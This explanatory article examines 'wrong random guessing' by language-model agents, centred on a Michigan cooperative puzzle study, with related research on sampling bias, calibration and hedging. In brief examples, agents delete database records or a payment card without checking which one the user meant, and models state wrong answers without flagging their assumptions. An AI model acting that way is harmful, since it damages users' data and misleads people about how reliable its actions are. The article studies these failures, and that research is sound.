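# Wrong random guessing by language-model agents under incomplete information

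## Two agents and a puzzle neither can solve alone

A language-model agent makes a wrong random guess when it lacks the information to choose between actions, picks one anyway and gets it wrong. The label comes from *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, a 2025 paper by Peng, Ma and colleagues at the University of Michigan, who divided the clues to a puzzle between two agents and had them solve it together. Some of the agents' mistakes were wrong guesses of this kind, while others were failures of logic, in which an agent had the facts it needed but drew the wrong conclusion. Agents can also guess outside puzzles, as when a coding agent finds two databases with similar names and deletes records from one without asking which its user meant.

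### Agents, actions and missing facts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a large language model as an AI model that has learned from a great deal of text to perform language tasks such as writing, translating or summarising. The model assigns probabilities to the words that could come next and draws one. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "I went to the", which might continue with "market" or "beach". The model can always produce a next word, even when nothing in the text determines which word it should be.

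Such a model becomes an agent when other software puts it in a loop with an environment. The software describes the current situation in text, the model writes down an action, and the software carries it out and returns the result as more text. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that there is no agreed definition of an agent and uses the term for an AI system with tools that let it take actions. The software developer Simon Willison describes an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". All of these descriptions involve a language model that acts in steps, by moving an object, running a command or sending a message, and sees the results.

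The actions open to an agent make up its action space, which depends on the environment. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) gives commands on a website as one example and a handful of external tools as another. It also counts written-out reasoning as part of the action space, though thoughts, unlike actions, change nothing in the environment. In its notation the agent picks its action at step *t* with probability

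π(aₜ | x, o₁…oₜ₋₁, a₁…aₜ₋₁)

where *x* is the task, the *o*'s are the observations so far and the *a*'s are the agent's earlier actions. Everything that can inform the choice stands to the right of the bar. If the deciding fact is not there, and the model did not pick it up in training, longer reasoning will not produce it. The agent has to get it from somewhere, and whether it can do so depends on whether its action space includes looking, waiting or asking.

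Agents in ordinary use do ask for what they're missing. When Anthropic analyzed why its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped work, 13% of the stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request and 12% were to request missing credentials or access.

A problem with a missing fact is different from a hard problem. Factoring a very long number is hard, but enough computing will do it because the problem includes all the information needed. In an example from *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025), Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. The arithmetic is trivial (*y* = *x*₀ − *x*₁, with *x*₁ = 1), but nobody can finish it without *x*₀, the number of eggs she started with. Li and colleagues call a problem underspecified if and only if the value it asks for cannot be inferred from the information given. They then look for the smallest set of missing values that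 would settle the answer, which for Janet is just *x*₀. Finding that set is a separate skill from solving the problem, since the models they tested often picked the wrong question to ask even where they could solve the complete problem.

*AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2025) describes a puzzle built around an information asymmetry, in which two partners each hold facts that the other lacks. An agent named Alice sees which shape belongs in which position but not the colours, while Bob sees the colour of each shape but not the positions. A single agent with both views could solve the puzzle, but most of the models had trouble once the views were split. The logic was no harder, but the agents now had to tell their partner the right things and use what they heard back.

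### The Michigan game

Peng and colleagues made a table-top game from the Einstein puzzle, a logic puzzle in which clues about neighbours determine who lives in which house. They presented the work as a poster at a 2025 workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference, and posted the paper online that October.

The table has a bin in each corner, and every object belongs in one of these four. There is also a common bin in the middle, and each player has its own bin. The players sit at the top and bottom edges, and each can reach the two corners on its own side. Both can reach the common bin, so they use it to pass objects across the table.

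One clue ties an object to a particular corner. Each of the others places two objects in the same bin, row or column, or on the same diagonal. Objects that share a row, column or diagonal must be in different bins. Since there are only four corners, knowing where one object goes is enough to place its partner. A row clue puts the partner at the other end of the row, a column clue puts it directly above or below, and a diagonal clue puts it in the opposite corner. Clues can also be combined. If A shares a row with B, and B shares a column with C, then A and C lie on a diagonal.

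There are 4ⁿ ways to put *n* objects into four corners, and each clue that adds new information divides the possibilities by four. A game with *n* objects therefore needs *n* clues, one to fix an object to a corner and *n* − 1 to relate the objects to one another. Peng and colleagues use minimal sets of clues, so removing any one clue leaves four possible arrangements. Because they divide each set between the two players, each player lacks clues needed to solve the puzzle.

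The agents take turns. On its turn, an agent can move one object, share one of its clues, ask its partner about one object, or pass. Each placement, question and message uses a step. The aim is to finish in as few steps as possible, and the game stops after 30. The environment blocks any move to the wrong corner, so an object in a corner is always in the right one. Failed attempts are recorded in a history that both agents see.

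Because of that last rule, a bad guess only uses up a step, and the refusal rules out one possibility. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that errors are recoverable in many simulated environments and that real settings are more difficult. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong records may get no refusal.

### The bear, the cup and the key

One example game has three clues and three objects, which all start in the common bin. Agent 1 sits at the bottom of the table, and its input text includes the clue that the bear goes top left. Agent 2 sits at the top, and its input text includes the clues that the bear and the cup share a row and that the cup and the key share a column. A placement is deducible for an agent if it follows from the facts that agent has, including any messages it has received and the outcomes of earlier moves.

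Three objects have 64 possible arrangements. Agent 1's clue fixes the bear and nothing else, so 16 remain for it, with the cup and the key free to go anywhere. The one placement it can deduce is out of its reach. Agent 2 is down to four arrangements:

| Bear | Cup | Key |
|---|---|---|
| top left | top right | bottom right |
| top right | top left | bottom left |
| bottom left | bottom right | top right |
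| bottom right | bottom left | top left |

Agent 2 can deduce from its two clues that the objects go in three different corners and that the bear and the key are diagonally opposite. But it cannot deduce where any single object goes, because each column of the table contains all four corners. If it drops the cup into the top left bin at this point, it has one chance in four of being right.

Now Agent 1 sends Agent 2 its clue that the bear goes top left. Only the first row of the table is still possible, so Agent 2 can deduce every placement. If Agent 2 then put the cup top left, that would be a reasoning mistake, because the clue rules it out.

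Agent 1 has learned nothing from sending the message and still faces 16 arrangements. A message from Agent 2 would help Agent 1 less than Agent 1's message helped Agent 2. Either of Agent 2's clues would leave Agent 1 with four arrangements. The row clue would let Agent 1 work out that the cup goes top right, but the key could still be in any corner. The column clue would not settle the position of either the cup or the key. In the terms of Li and colleagues, the smallest set of missing facts that settles the puzzle contains one fact for Agent 2 and two for Agent 1.

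If Agent 2 goes first, the pair can finish in five steps without guessing:

1. Agent 2 shares the column clue.
2. Agent 1 shares that the bear goes top left.
3. Agent 2 puts the cup top right.
4. Agent 1 sees that the environment has accepted the cup there, combines this with the column clue, and puts the key bottom right.
5. Agent 2 puts the bear top left.

Two lucky guesses, one for the cup and one for the key, would have finished it in three.

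### Four communication settings

Peng and colleagues ran the game under four sets of rules about talking. In the main tests both agents played under the same rules.

| Setting | Share a clue unprompted | Ask about an object | Answer a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provide and seek | yes | yes | yes |
| Provide only | yes | no | no questions arise |
| Seek only | no | yes | yes |
| None | no | no | no |

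With provide and seek, Agent 2 can ask about the bear or Agent 1 can volunteer its clue. With provide only, Agent 2 cannot ask, so it depends on Agent 1 to volunteer the clue it needs. With seek only, Agent 1 cannot share the bear's position until Agent 2 asks.

Without communication, the agents have only each other's moves as evidence, so some guessing is unavoidable. Agent 2 might try the cup in the top left, have the move rejected, and then try the top right. Once the environment accepts the cup there, Agent 2 can deduce the rest, because only one row of its table has the cup in that corner. Agent 1 never receives the column clue, so it has to try the key in the bottom bins until a move is accepted.

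A wrong guess therefore means different things in different settings. An agent that guesses under the "none" rules may have had no better option, but under provide and seek it could often have gotten the missing fact by asking its partner.

### The models that played

The players were three small open models (Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters each, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7 billion) and OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the small models, or trained them further, on examples of the game, and gave GPT-4o only a longer and more detailed prompt. Each small model had two variants, one that wrote out its reasoning before acting and one that gave only the action. The tests covered 300 games.

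The training examples came from a planner, a conventional search program that played each side using only what that side could know. For the variants that reason, GPT-4o wrote a short rationale for each of the planner's moves. The planner sometimes had to guess when the rules banned communication or allowed it in only one direction. It guessed only when it had no better move, trying the bins within reach one by one until the environment accepted the object. The researchers deliberately kept examples with several failed tries, because a model learns little about how to guess from a run in which the first guess is correct.

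The prompts for the small reasoning models also contained sample thoughts, and in one of them the agent tried a random move when it did not know where a block belonged. That sample appeared even in the provide-and-seek prompt, alongside one in which the agent asked its partner. The corresponding line in GPT-4o's prompt suggested asking. Some of the small models' guessing may therefore imitate the random-move sample, which makes it weaker evidence of how language models behave without such examples.

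The models also all date from 2024, and newer ones do far better on at least one similar task. Cadet and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved 43.3% of five-piece puzzles with no feedback, while GPT-5 and Claude-4.0 solved all 30, usually with the agents telling each other everything in the first two turns. But their puzzle lets an agent put all it knows into a single message. The Michigan game allows only one clue per turn, and each clue uses up a step, so an agent has to choose what to say and when to stop talking and move.

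## What makes an action a wrong random guess

Peng and colleagues define a wrong random guess as follows: "The agent, lacking sufficient information, guesses randomly and places the object incorrectly." The definition has three conditions. The agent must have placed the object, so asking a question, sharing a clue or passing its turn doesn't count. It must have lacked the information to tell where the object belonged, and the place it chose must have been wrong.

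A wrong random guess contrasts with "wrong rule understanding", in which an agent fails to work out the right location "when it should be able to do so". The two errors look the same on the table because in both, an agent tries a corner and the environment rejects the move. They differ in what the agent could have worked out beforehand. "Reasoning error" is a better name for the second, because an agent can understand every rule and still make a mistake when combining the clues.

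Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ACCORD*, make much the same distinction for agents that operate everyday apps or do household chores in a text simulation. They call a failure "incomplete" if the agent never obtained a fact its action depended on, and "overlooked" if the action contradicts something already in the agent's context. In one incomplete failure, a user wants a payment card deleted across several apps, but the agent deletes it in one and assumes without checking that no other app stores it. Both kinds were common among the failures they examined. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) applies the same distinction to question answering, where a model may fail to use the text it was given or the text may not contain the answer.

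### Testing whether the answer was deducible

Peng and colleagues sort the errors with scripts that read the game's logs, so no person or model has to judge what an agent was thinking. The logs record which clues the agent held at each step, but what those clues imply still has to be worked out.

The planner that produced the training games and a program that checks moves before the environment carries them out both test whether an object's place was deducible by expanding a graph. Objects and bins are points in the graph, and each clue is a line between two points. Both combine lines that meet into new lines until no new ones appear. If the final graph includes a line from an object to a corner, the object's place was deducible.

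Simple arithmetic shows how the clues combine. Give each corner two digits, the first for top (0) or bottom (1) and the second for left (0) or right (1). Top left is then 00, top right 01, bottom left 10 and bottom right 11. A row clue adds 01, a column clue adds 10, a diagonal clue adds 11 and a same-bin clue adds 00, with each digit added separately and 1 + 1 counting as 0. In the example with the bear, the cup and the key, Agent 2 holds the clues that the bear and the cup share a row and that the cup and the key share a column. Once Agent 1 has told it that the bear goes top left, it can calculate:

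- bear = 00 (top left)
- cup = 00 + 01 = 01 (top right)
- key = 01 + 10 = 11 (bottom right)

Two successive row clues add up to 00, which means the same bin. Peng and colleagues make a mistake about this in their illustration, where they write that if A shares a row with B, and B with C, then A and C share a row. Under the game's rules, objects that share a row sit at opposite ends of it, so A and C belong in the same bin.

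The clues therefore determine an object's place only if a chain of them connects the object to a corner. Before Agent 1's message, Agent 2's clues connect the three objects to one another but not to any corner. Everything the facts imply counts, even what a particular model is too weak to derive, as in the test that Li and colleagues use for underspecified problems.

Feedback from the environment also counts as information. When the environment accepts an object in a corner, this is equivalent to a clue tying the object to that corner. A refusal only shows where an object does not go, which a graph of clues cannot represent. A fuller test is to list every arrangement consistent with what the agent has seen and check whether the object is in the same corner in all of them.

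### Cases from the bear, the cup and the key

Suppose Agent 2 puts the cup in the top right corner, where it belongs, before hearing anything from Agent 1. The environment accepts the cup, so Agent 2 has guessed without making an error. Had it picked top left with the same information, it would have made a wrong random guess. A count of wrong guesses therefore misses the lucky ones, which make up one guess in four on average when all four corners are equally likely. Peng and colleagues allowed for lucky guesses when they had GPT-4o write rationales for the planner's moves in games without communication. They warned in the prompt that a move with no clear reason might be a guess that was "correct by luck", and told GPT-4o to make clear when a move was a guess.

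An agent can also be guessing after it has ruled out some options. Suppose the agents cannot talk, and Agent 1 has seen Agent 2 try the key in both top corners without success. Agent 1 now knows that the key goes bottom left or bottom right. It tries bottom left and is wrong. Its odds had improved from one in four to one in two, but it still could not tell which corner was right, so this is a wrong random guess. If Agent 1 then tries the key anywhere but bottom right, it makes a reasoning error, because that is the only corner left.

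A mistake is not a wrong random guess if the agent had enough information to infer the right action, however hard the inference. After Agent 1 has shared the bear's position, Agent 2 can work out where the key goes from the bear's corner, the row clue and the column clue. The key belongs in the bottom right, which Agent 2 can't reach, so it should leave the key for its partner. If it tries the key in the top left instead, it makes a reasoning error, even if it couldn't follow the inference and wrote beforehand that it had no idea where the key went and would try a bin at random.

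Retrying a bin is harder to classify. Suppose Agent 2 has received no message, tries to put the cup in the top left bin, is refused, and tries top left again. It still can't deduce which of the other three corners is correct, so read literally, the definition makes the second attempt another wrong random guess. But Agent 2 could deduce that top left was wrong, and the prompts include an instruction not to repeat an incorrect move. In Jiang and colleagues' terms, the action contradicts information already in the context. It makes more sense to call it a reasoning error and to change the condition about information slightly, so that an incorrect action is a wrong random guess if nothing the agent knew ruled that action out. This wording also covers the ordinary cases, since facts that establish the right corner rule out the other three.

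The definition fits poorly when an agent acts on a false message. Suppose Agent 1 mistakenly tells Agent 2 that the bear goes top right. Agent 2 applies its row clue, concludes that the cup goes top left, and tries to put it there, but the environment refuses the move. The true facts Agent 2 had did not determine where the cup goes, so under a strict reading of the definition this is a wrong random guess. But the move wasn't random, and Agent 2's logic was sound. "Misinformed action" would describe it better. The Michigan categories include giving a partner wrong information in reply to a question, but that is the sender's error and leaves open how to classify the receiver's move. After the refusal, Agent 2 can work out that the message was false, because the message and the row clue together put the cup in the corner that the environment just refused. Relying on the message again would therefore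 be Agent 2's own mistake.

Some moves place an object without guessing which corner it belongs in. For example, if the key starts in Agent 2's own bin, Agent 2 can pass it to the common bin without knowing where it belongs. This is not a wrong guess, though it may waste a step if the key belongs in one of Agent 2's own corners. The planner also tries the common bin when it has to guess.

### What "random" means here

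None of these verdicts depends on how the agent picked among the options still open to it. A guess counts as "random" if the answer was not deducible, even if the agent favored some options over others. Language models seldom give each option an equal chance, even when prompted to.

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) had models play a security agent that must inspect one of four servers, A to D. The prompt told the model to select each server with equal probability. Over 1,024 separate calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose C 70% of the time and B about 30%, and almost never chose A or D. An attacker who noticed this pattern would succeed 99.9% of the time by attacking D, compared with 75% if the model chose evenly.

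GPT-4o, one of the models that played the Michigan game, has equally strong habits. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked it 200 times for each of several random picks:

| Request | Most frequent answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% |
| Coin flip | heads | 85% |
| Whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% |
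| Letter of the alphabet | G | 47% |

When told not to pick 42, GPT-4o answered 37 in 52% of calls. It could describe the distributions it failed to produce. When asked in a single call to write out the probabilities for a target distribution, it came within a total variation distance of 0.05 of the target on every task, meaning that at most 5% of answers would have to change for the two distributions to match.

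The order of the options can also affect which one a model chooses. Gu and colleagues asked models to choose evenly from "left, right, up, down, fire", and the models favoured "up". When "up" and "down" moved to the front of the list, the models switched to "left" and "right". The Michigan prompts always name the corners in the same order, starting with top left, so that order could influence where agents guess.

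Gu and colleagues found that raising the temperature, which makes a model's less likely words more probable, did not remove the bias. Peng and colleagues used a low temperature of 0.2, which has the opposite effect. It raises each probability to the fifth power and rescales the results so they add up to one. If a single word decides between two bins, a 60–40 preference becomes about 88–12.

Much of the bias seems to come from the later stages of training. Gu and colleagues found that OLMo3-7B-Think, when asked for a random digit, gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%. In the version that had completed only the first stage, learning to predict text, no digit had a probability above 14%. Jang and colleagues found a similar change in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, at the sizes used in the Michigan game. When the models were asked to choose evenly among the numbers 1 to 5, training to follow instructions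 increased the distance from an even distribution from 0.11 to 0.45 in Llama and from 0.18 to 0.80 in Qwen. With five options, a distance of 0.80 means that the model gives practically the same answer every time. The extra training for the Michigan game may have changed these biases.

The bias varies with the prompt's language and the task. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi-K2.5 chose almost evenly among the whole numbers from −10 to 10 when the prompt was in English, but always gave the same answer when it was in Chinese. Most models in those tests picked four-digit PINs almost evenly. Having a model first write a random string to use as the source of randomness may not remove the bias. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every model tested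 used some characters too often in such strings.

A model may also not try to choose at random. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, separated the decision to randomize from the ability to do it. Two models played a racing game in which the best strategy is to pick the next horse at random, and each turn, each model received a randomly drawn horse it could use. The weaker models kept to their own strategies even when the prompt told them that random play was optimal. The stronger ones used the random draw more often after that hint, especially against each other.

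Always trying the same option first does not necessarily make guesses less accurate. If each of four corners is equally likely to be right, an agent that always starts with the top left will succeed on its first try one time in four, the same as an agent that picks a corner uniformly at random. The habit does harm when the right answers are unevenly distributed or an opponent can learn it. It could also cause trouble when several copies of one model make the same wrong guess.

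### Invented facts, exploration and partial evidence

A hallucinated fact is an unsupported statement, whereas a guess in the Michigan sense is an action. The two often occur together. An agent may write "the cup belongs top left" without any basis and then put the cup there. Or it may write that it does not know and will try top left, which is a guess without an invented fact. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents behave on everyday tasks, distinguishes the two cases. An agent that proceeds with "flagged assumptions" identifies what it is assuming, while one that proceeds with "unflagged assumptions" treats unsupported information as established. Jiang and colleagues blur this difference by calling any action taken without the required information effectively a hallucination. The cup placement fails in either case, but a user who reads the flagged version can object before relying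 on the result.

Exploration means trying something to learn from the outcome. When the Michigan agents cannot talk, exploring is often the best they can do. Li and colleagues give the average number of random tries needed to find a correct option, when no option is tried twice, as (*n* + 1)/(*s* + 1), where *n* is the number of options and *s* the number of correct ones. For an agent that could reach all four corners, the average is 2.5 tries, of which 1.5 are wrong. Those failures meet every condition for a wrong random guess, even though the agent may have played as well as possible.

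The definition is hardest to apply when evidence is partial. A clue in the Michigan game either settles an object's place or leaves several corners equally likely, but most evidence only makes one answer more probable than another. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to delete an outdated database, and the agent finds one with "old" in its name. The name is good evidence but does not prove that nobody uses the database. If the agent deletes it and turns out to be wrong, a strict test of deducibility treats the mistake like a wrong call on a coin toss. Since very little outside a puzzle follows with certainty, the test would classify almost every unlucky action this way. Applying the definition therefore requires deciding how much evidence is enough, which depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily the agent could check.

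An agent's confidence alone is a poor guide to whether its action is a wrong random guess. Jiang and colleagues found that agents skipped looking things up when they had a strong enough expectation, even if it did not fit their environment. Some agents found a relevant note or document and, without opening it, wrote code that assumed a particular format. Such an agent may have seen many similar files in training and still have no evidence about the current one.

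### What more reasoning can repair

Wrong random guesses and reasoning errors need different remedies. More careful reasoning can prevent a reasoning error, but it cannot supply the fact an agent was missing when it guessed.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, on factual questions they had to answer from memory. For most of them, longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy or reduce hallucinations, and GPT-5 mini hallucinated more when it reasoned for longer. Where hallucinations increased, it was largely because models attempted more questions. In some cases, longer reasoning also led a model to invent details that supported its existing beliefs.

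Reasoning can still help an agent notice that it lacks a fact, and then ask for it or decline to answer. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models often notice the gap but answer anyway. They tested models on answerable and unanswerable questions, including school maths problems with one value removed. The models needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing, yet they reasoned for at least as long on the unanswerable questions as on the answerable ones. Versions of the same models trained to follow instructions, without the extra training in reasoning, were better at declining to answer.

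Extra information doesn't fix reasoning errors either. In most of the failures that Jiang and colleagues examined in a household simulation, the agent already had the fact it needed but acted against it. Often the agent had seen the fact many steps earlier or in a long response full of irrelevant detail.

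## How guessing is measured

The most direct way to count wrong random guesses is to compare each failed move with what the agent knew at the time. This works in games where software records every clue and message. Elsewhere, researchers have to rely on weaker signs, such as the probabilities an agent states or the wording of its answers.

### Counting from logs

Peng and colleagues use scripts to tell wrong random guesses from reasoning errors. The scripts always produce the same labels from the same log, which rules out disagreement between raters, but a mistaken rule in a script would still produce consistently wrong labels. The researchers therefore also compared the labels with the logged behavior by hand for a sample of games, and report that they matched.

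The results below are for Llama 3.1, the best of the small models, playing without a verifier (a program that checks a proposed action before the environment carries it out).

| Setting | Total steps | Wrong random guesses, % of steps | Wrong random guesses, % of moves | Reasoning errors, % of steps | Reasoning errors, % of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provide and seek | 6,704 | 8.64 | 11.64 | 28.22 | 38.15 |
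| Provide only | 7,293 | 4.25 | 7.90 | 19.07 | 35.46 |
| Seek only | 6,427 | 5.76 | 8.07 | 27.40 | 38.41 |
| None | 5,308 | 16.11 | 17.54 | 27.35 | 29.79 |

Reasoning errors outnumbered wrong guesses in every setting. With provide and seek, the ratio was more than three to one, so this model failed far more often by combining known facts incorrectly than by guessing missing ones.

The two percentages for each error differ because steps include questions, shared clues and passes as well as moves. With provide and seek, 8.64% of 6,704 steps is 579 wrong random guesses, about two per game over 300 test games. Those guesses were 11.64% of the moves, so the agents must have made just under 5,000 moves. A footnote in the paper gives 4,681 moves, which doesn't match these percentages.

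Whether wrong guesses are counted per step or per move can change a comparison between agents. Agents that could only provide clues made about a quarter fewer wrong guesses per step than agents that could only seek them, but the two rates per move were almost the same, at 7.90% and 8.07%. The provide-only agents spent about 42% of their steps sharing clues, and nearly four in five of those messages repeated something one of the agents had already shared. Those messages counted as steps, which lowered the per-step rate of wrong guesses.

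Neither percentage measures how often an agent guesses when it lacks a fact. The scripts would have to count every turn on which the agent lacked the fact, including those on which it asked or waited. Agents that cannot talk face many more such turns, so their 16.11% does not mean that they were more inclined to guess. They also worked without written reasoning, while the agents in all other settings used it, because Peng and colleagues analyzed the best-performing variant for each setting.

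Adding up the error rates overstates how many steps contain an error, because one action can have several labels. For example, an agent that doesn't know where an object belongs might try to put it in a corner the agent cannot reach. With provide and seek, the error rates add up to 66% of steps, but only about 56% of steps contain an error.

### Guesses that succeed

The Michigan label covers only guesses that fail. If an agent chooses among *k* options that are equally likely to be right, it fails with probability (*k* − 1)/*k*. On average, then, *G* guesses produce

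*E* = *G* × (*k* − 1)/*k*

errors, and the number of guesses behind *E* errors is

*G* = *E* × *k*/(*k* − 1).

If the agents had always guessed among all four corners, the 579 wrong guesses would imply 772 guesses in total, 193 of them correct. If they had always narrowed the choice to two corners, the total would be 1,158, half of them correct. The error count therefore misses a larger share of guesses when agents have fewer options left.

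The true figure probably lies between these two, because each refusal removes an option. An agent that could reach all four corners and tried them in turn would make 2.25 guesses on average, 1.5 of them wrong. If the first three corners fail, the agent can deduce the fourth, so the last placement is not a guess. At that ratio, 579 errors correspond to about 870 guesses. The estimate assumes that agents never retry a corner after a refusal. A retry always fails, so if the scripts count retries as wrong guesses, the estimate includes lucky guesses that never happened.

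Researchers would not need an estimate if they ran the same check on the placements that the environment accepted. An accepted placement is a lucky guess if the agent could not have deduced it, and the logs contain all the information needed to determine this.

Guesses could be counted the same way in other puzzles. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses Minesweeper, a game in which each open cell shows how many mines are next to it. A solver program works out which cells are provably safe, and the researchers keep only boards that it can finish without guessing, so there is always a provably safe cell to open. An agent that opens a cell that might hold a mine is therefore guessing unnecessarily, even if the cell turns out to be empty.

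Outside puzzles, researchers rarely have a complete list of what an agent knew and what followed from it. If a user's instruction is vague, for instance, someone first has to judge what it left open.

### Asking for probabilities

Researchers can also ask an agent, when it acts, how likely it thinks each option is, and score its answers once they know the truth. The usual measure comes from weather forecasting, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed what is now known as the Brier score. In its simplest form, a forecaster gives a probability *p* that something is true, and the outcome *x* is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is not. The score for that forecast is

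(*p* − *x*)²

and the overall score is the average across forecasts. Zero is perfect, and 1 is the worst possible score.

Suppose an agent has to place the cup in one of four corners, each equally likely to be correct. If it gives its chosen corner a probability of 0.9, it scores 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. It is right one time in four, so its average score is 0.61. An agent that gives its chosen corner a probability of 0.25 scores 0.5625 when right and 0.0625 when wrong, for an average of about 0.19. Both agents are wrong equally often, but the first badly overestimates its chance of being right.

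More generally, if the true chance of being right is *q*, the average score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The term *q*(1 − *q*) reflects uncertainty that the agent cannot remove without more information. The term (*p* − *q*)² is the penalty for stating a probability *p* that differs from the true probability *q*. This penalty is zero only when *p* = *q*, so an agent gets its best average score by stating the true probability.

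In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) used this score in a chess variant in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. The king is royal at first, but from the fourth turn a player can secretly transfer that status to another piece, and can do so again after 15 more moves. On every turn, the model gave a move and probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was, and the software logged the true location.

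The main model was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, which played 80 games against a simple chess program. In 62 captures, it had put the probability that the captured piece was royal at 50% or more, but it was right only once. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model would have been right in at least 31 of those captures on average.

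The model's Brier score at captures was 0.1445, compared with 0.0203 for an even forecast, which gave each of the opponent's remaining pieces the same probability. Nearly all of that gap came from the high-confidence captures. Joshi ran the games in two batches, and in both the model's score was about seven times as bad as the even forecast's.

Captures are a skewed sample, because a piece that is easy to capture is less likely to be the royal one, so Joshi also scored the probabilities on every turn after the opening, when the royal piece could have changed. The model still did worse than the even forecast, but by a smaller margin than at captures.

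The royal piece may also have been close to impossible to find. Against this opponent, none of the predictors Joshi tried could reliably beat a forecast that gave every piece the same probability, not even a hand-built tracker with full access to the game's internal state. The model's confidence was still unjustified, because if nobody can tell which piece is royal, each piece should get a low probability.

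A model can have many reasons to capture a piece other than guessing, so a capture that follows a wrong belief is not necessarily a wrong random guess. Joshi examined 91 captures made after the model had named at least two candidates for the royal piece. In 67 of them, the model took a piece it had not named. The 61 high-confidence failures are therefore firm evidence of bad beliefs, but some of the captures may have been good moves.

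Joshi is the study's only author, and most of its results concern a single model. A separate benchmark had already ranked that model the worst calibrated of 15. Stronger models did better in the few high-confidence captures they made:

| Model | Correct high-confidence captures |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, longer output limit | 4 of 10 |
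| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 |

None of the models was right more than half the time. With so few captures, most of the differences between them could be due to chance. The 1-in-62 result is weak evidence about how the best current models behave.

Results also depend on whether researchers ask for the probabilities on isolated positions or during full games. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a valid move and usable probabilities in 89% of its responses on isolated positions, but in only 61% during full games. Testing only isolated positions would have overstated the model's reliability in full games.

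### Looking for hedges

Users rarely see probabilities, so they may not know that an answer is a guess unless it contains a hedge such as "I think" or "might". Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested how much such wording reveals in *Wrong with Confidence*. In May 2026, they asked five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version that left out the subject. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

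The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer in 33.7% of the incomplete cases, and answered the rest. Of those answers, 52.0% were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. Some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses, but others may not have been guesses, because some of the shortened questions still contained strong hints.

Across the complete and incomplete versions of the questions, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedges appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions (5.7%) stated an assumption about the missing subject or noted that something was missing. Sadi and colleagues found these by searching for particular phrases, so they may have missed some.

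Hedges appeared more often on wrong answers than on right ones (24.7% against 11.1%), but they were a poor guide to which answers were wrong. If someone picked one wrong answer and one right answer at random and guessed that the more hesitant one was wrong, tossing a coin when both were equally hesitant, they would be correct 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This measure is called AUROC.

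Sadi and colleagues' 75.3% figure for unhedged answers includes both plain statements and answers with "likely" or "generally". Most errors read like ordinary statements of fact, and only 2.1% of wrong answers used words such as "definitely", so the figure does not mean that the models insisted they were right. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have contributed, since it left little room for caveats or questions. The models only answered questions, so the results may not apply to agents that can look things up or act.

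Two of the study's authors rated the answers, and they agreed on 92.5% of those they both rated for correctness. But both had marked replies that only asked for the missing fact as wrong. A later review, assisted by an AI model, reclassified 247 replies as abstentions, meaning that the tested model had declined to answer for lack of information. These included nearly every request for clarification in the data. Without the review, the study would have counted sensible questions as wrong guesses.

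### Why success rates hide guessing

Many tests of agents report only whether the agent completed the task, so a lucky guess counts as a success. In the Michigan game, an agent can also succeed after wrong guesses, because a refusal uses only one step and the agent can often keep trying bins and still finish within the limit of 30. Llama 3.1 had its highest success rate, 84.67%, without communication, which was also the setting where it made the most wrong guesses. Its success rate was 58.67% with provide and seek, and lowest, at 37.00%, with provide only, where wrong guesses were rarest. The lack of communication was not enough by itself to produce a high success rate, since the variant with written reasoning completed only 38.33% of games in the same setting.

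Step counts can show differences that the success rate misses. When 12 students played with the agents, this time with a verifier, they finished every game in every setting. With an agent that could not communicate, they took 1.86 times as many steps as the planner's best solution, compared with 1.33 to 1.41 times with the other agents. But step counts depend on luck as well as on how well an agent guesses. In games that require guessing, the planner's best solution assumes every guess is right the first time, so even an agent that guesses as well as possible will usually take more steps.

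A win can also come from a move that had nothing to do with the agent's beliefs. In one of Joshi's games, the model assigned a 70% probability to the royal piece being on one square, 20% to a second square, and zero to a third. It then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons and won because that piece was royal.

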